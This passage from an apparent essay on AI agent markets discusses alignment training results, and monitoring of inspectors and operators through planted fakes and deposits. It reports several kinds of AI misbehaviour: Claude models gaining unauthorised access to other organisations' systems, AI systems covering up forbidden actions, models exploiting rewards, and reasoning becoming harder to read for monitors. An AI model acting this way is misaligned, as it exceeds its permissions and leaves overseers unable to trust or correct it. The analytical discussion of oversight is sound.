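Training a model on examples that resemble a test may improve its result on that test without improving much else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also trained the model on conversations in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, which is quite different from the test, where the AI itself had to act. This training produced a similar improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the explanations mattered greatly, and misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit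 Anthropic's principles.

These results show that training can make good conduct carry over to new situations, which a market needs when its rules don't cover a case. But they come from a few fictional dilemmas, none of which involved a sale. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if other training encouraged it. An operator that later trained an agent for trading profit might encourage this.

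Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was drawing on how AIs behave in fiction instead of on the character it had learned in training. Businesses often give their agents new names, so a market that admits an agent because of the model's test results should test it under the name and instructions it will use.

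Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants Claude to have, warns that the model may not always live up to them. Anthropic has also published an assessment of four real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

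Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, adds that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch such behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. A market operator usually has no access to that activity, so it would have to rely on the developer's word or on an independent auditor.

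In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Market designers can take both judgements into account. A market can benefit from trained honesty without knowing which agents have it, as long as one agent without it can do only limited damage.

### Who guards the guardians?

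An inspector, a mediator or a market operator can cheat too. Hurwicz, who founded mechanism design, made this the subject of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He distinguished the game that a designer prescribes from the one people actually play, in which they can also break the rules. A designer who assumes that enforcers will follow instructions ignores the ways they could break them.

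David Rahman proposed one solution in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). The employer sometimes secretly asks a worker to shirk, so it knows what an attentive monitor should report. A data-set market could do the same by planting known fakes among the files an inspector checks. An inspector that approves everything without looking saves the 20 that each test costs. Suppose one file in 20 is a planted fake, a test catches 90% of fakes, and an inspector that passes a planted fake loses its deposit D. Testing is worthwhile if 0.05 × 0.9 × D is at least 20, so D must be at least about 444. An honest inspector would still lose about 2 per file on average because its tests miss some planted fakes, and its fee would have to cover this.

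Planted fakes catch a lazy inspector but not a bribed one, which can tell that the file from the seller who bribed it is not a plant. Hiding sellers' identities from inspectors would help, but a seller could still mark its file in an agreed way. The method also relies on the market operator to plant the fakes and judge the results honestly.

The market's operator has a reason to act honestly if it earns a fee on every sale and would lose its customers after a scandal. But the deposits it holds may give it a larger reason to cheat. Suppose the market sells 1,000 data sets a day, and for each sale the operator charges a fee of 5 and holds a deposit of 150 from the seller for 30 days. It then collects 5,000 a day in fees and holds 4.5 million in deposits, which equals 900 days of fees. An operator that values money now much more than money later might take the deposits and disappear.

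Spreading control among several organisations makes this harder, as it did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town. A blockchain spreads control more widely still. In both cases, the parties that share control can collude. If enough of them agree to cheat, nobody is left to enforce the rules, so the market depends on some of them refusing.
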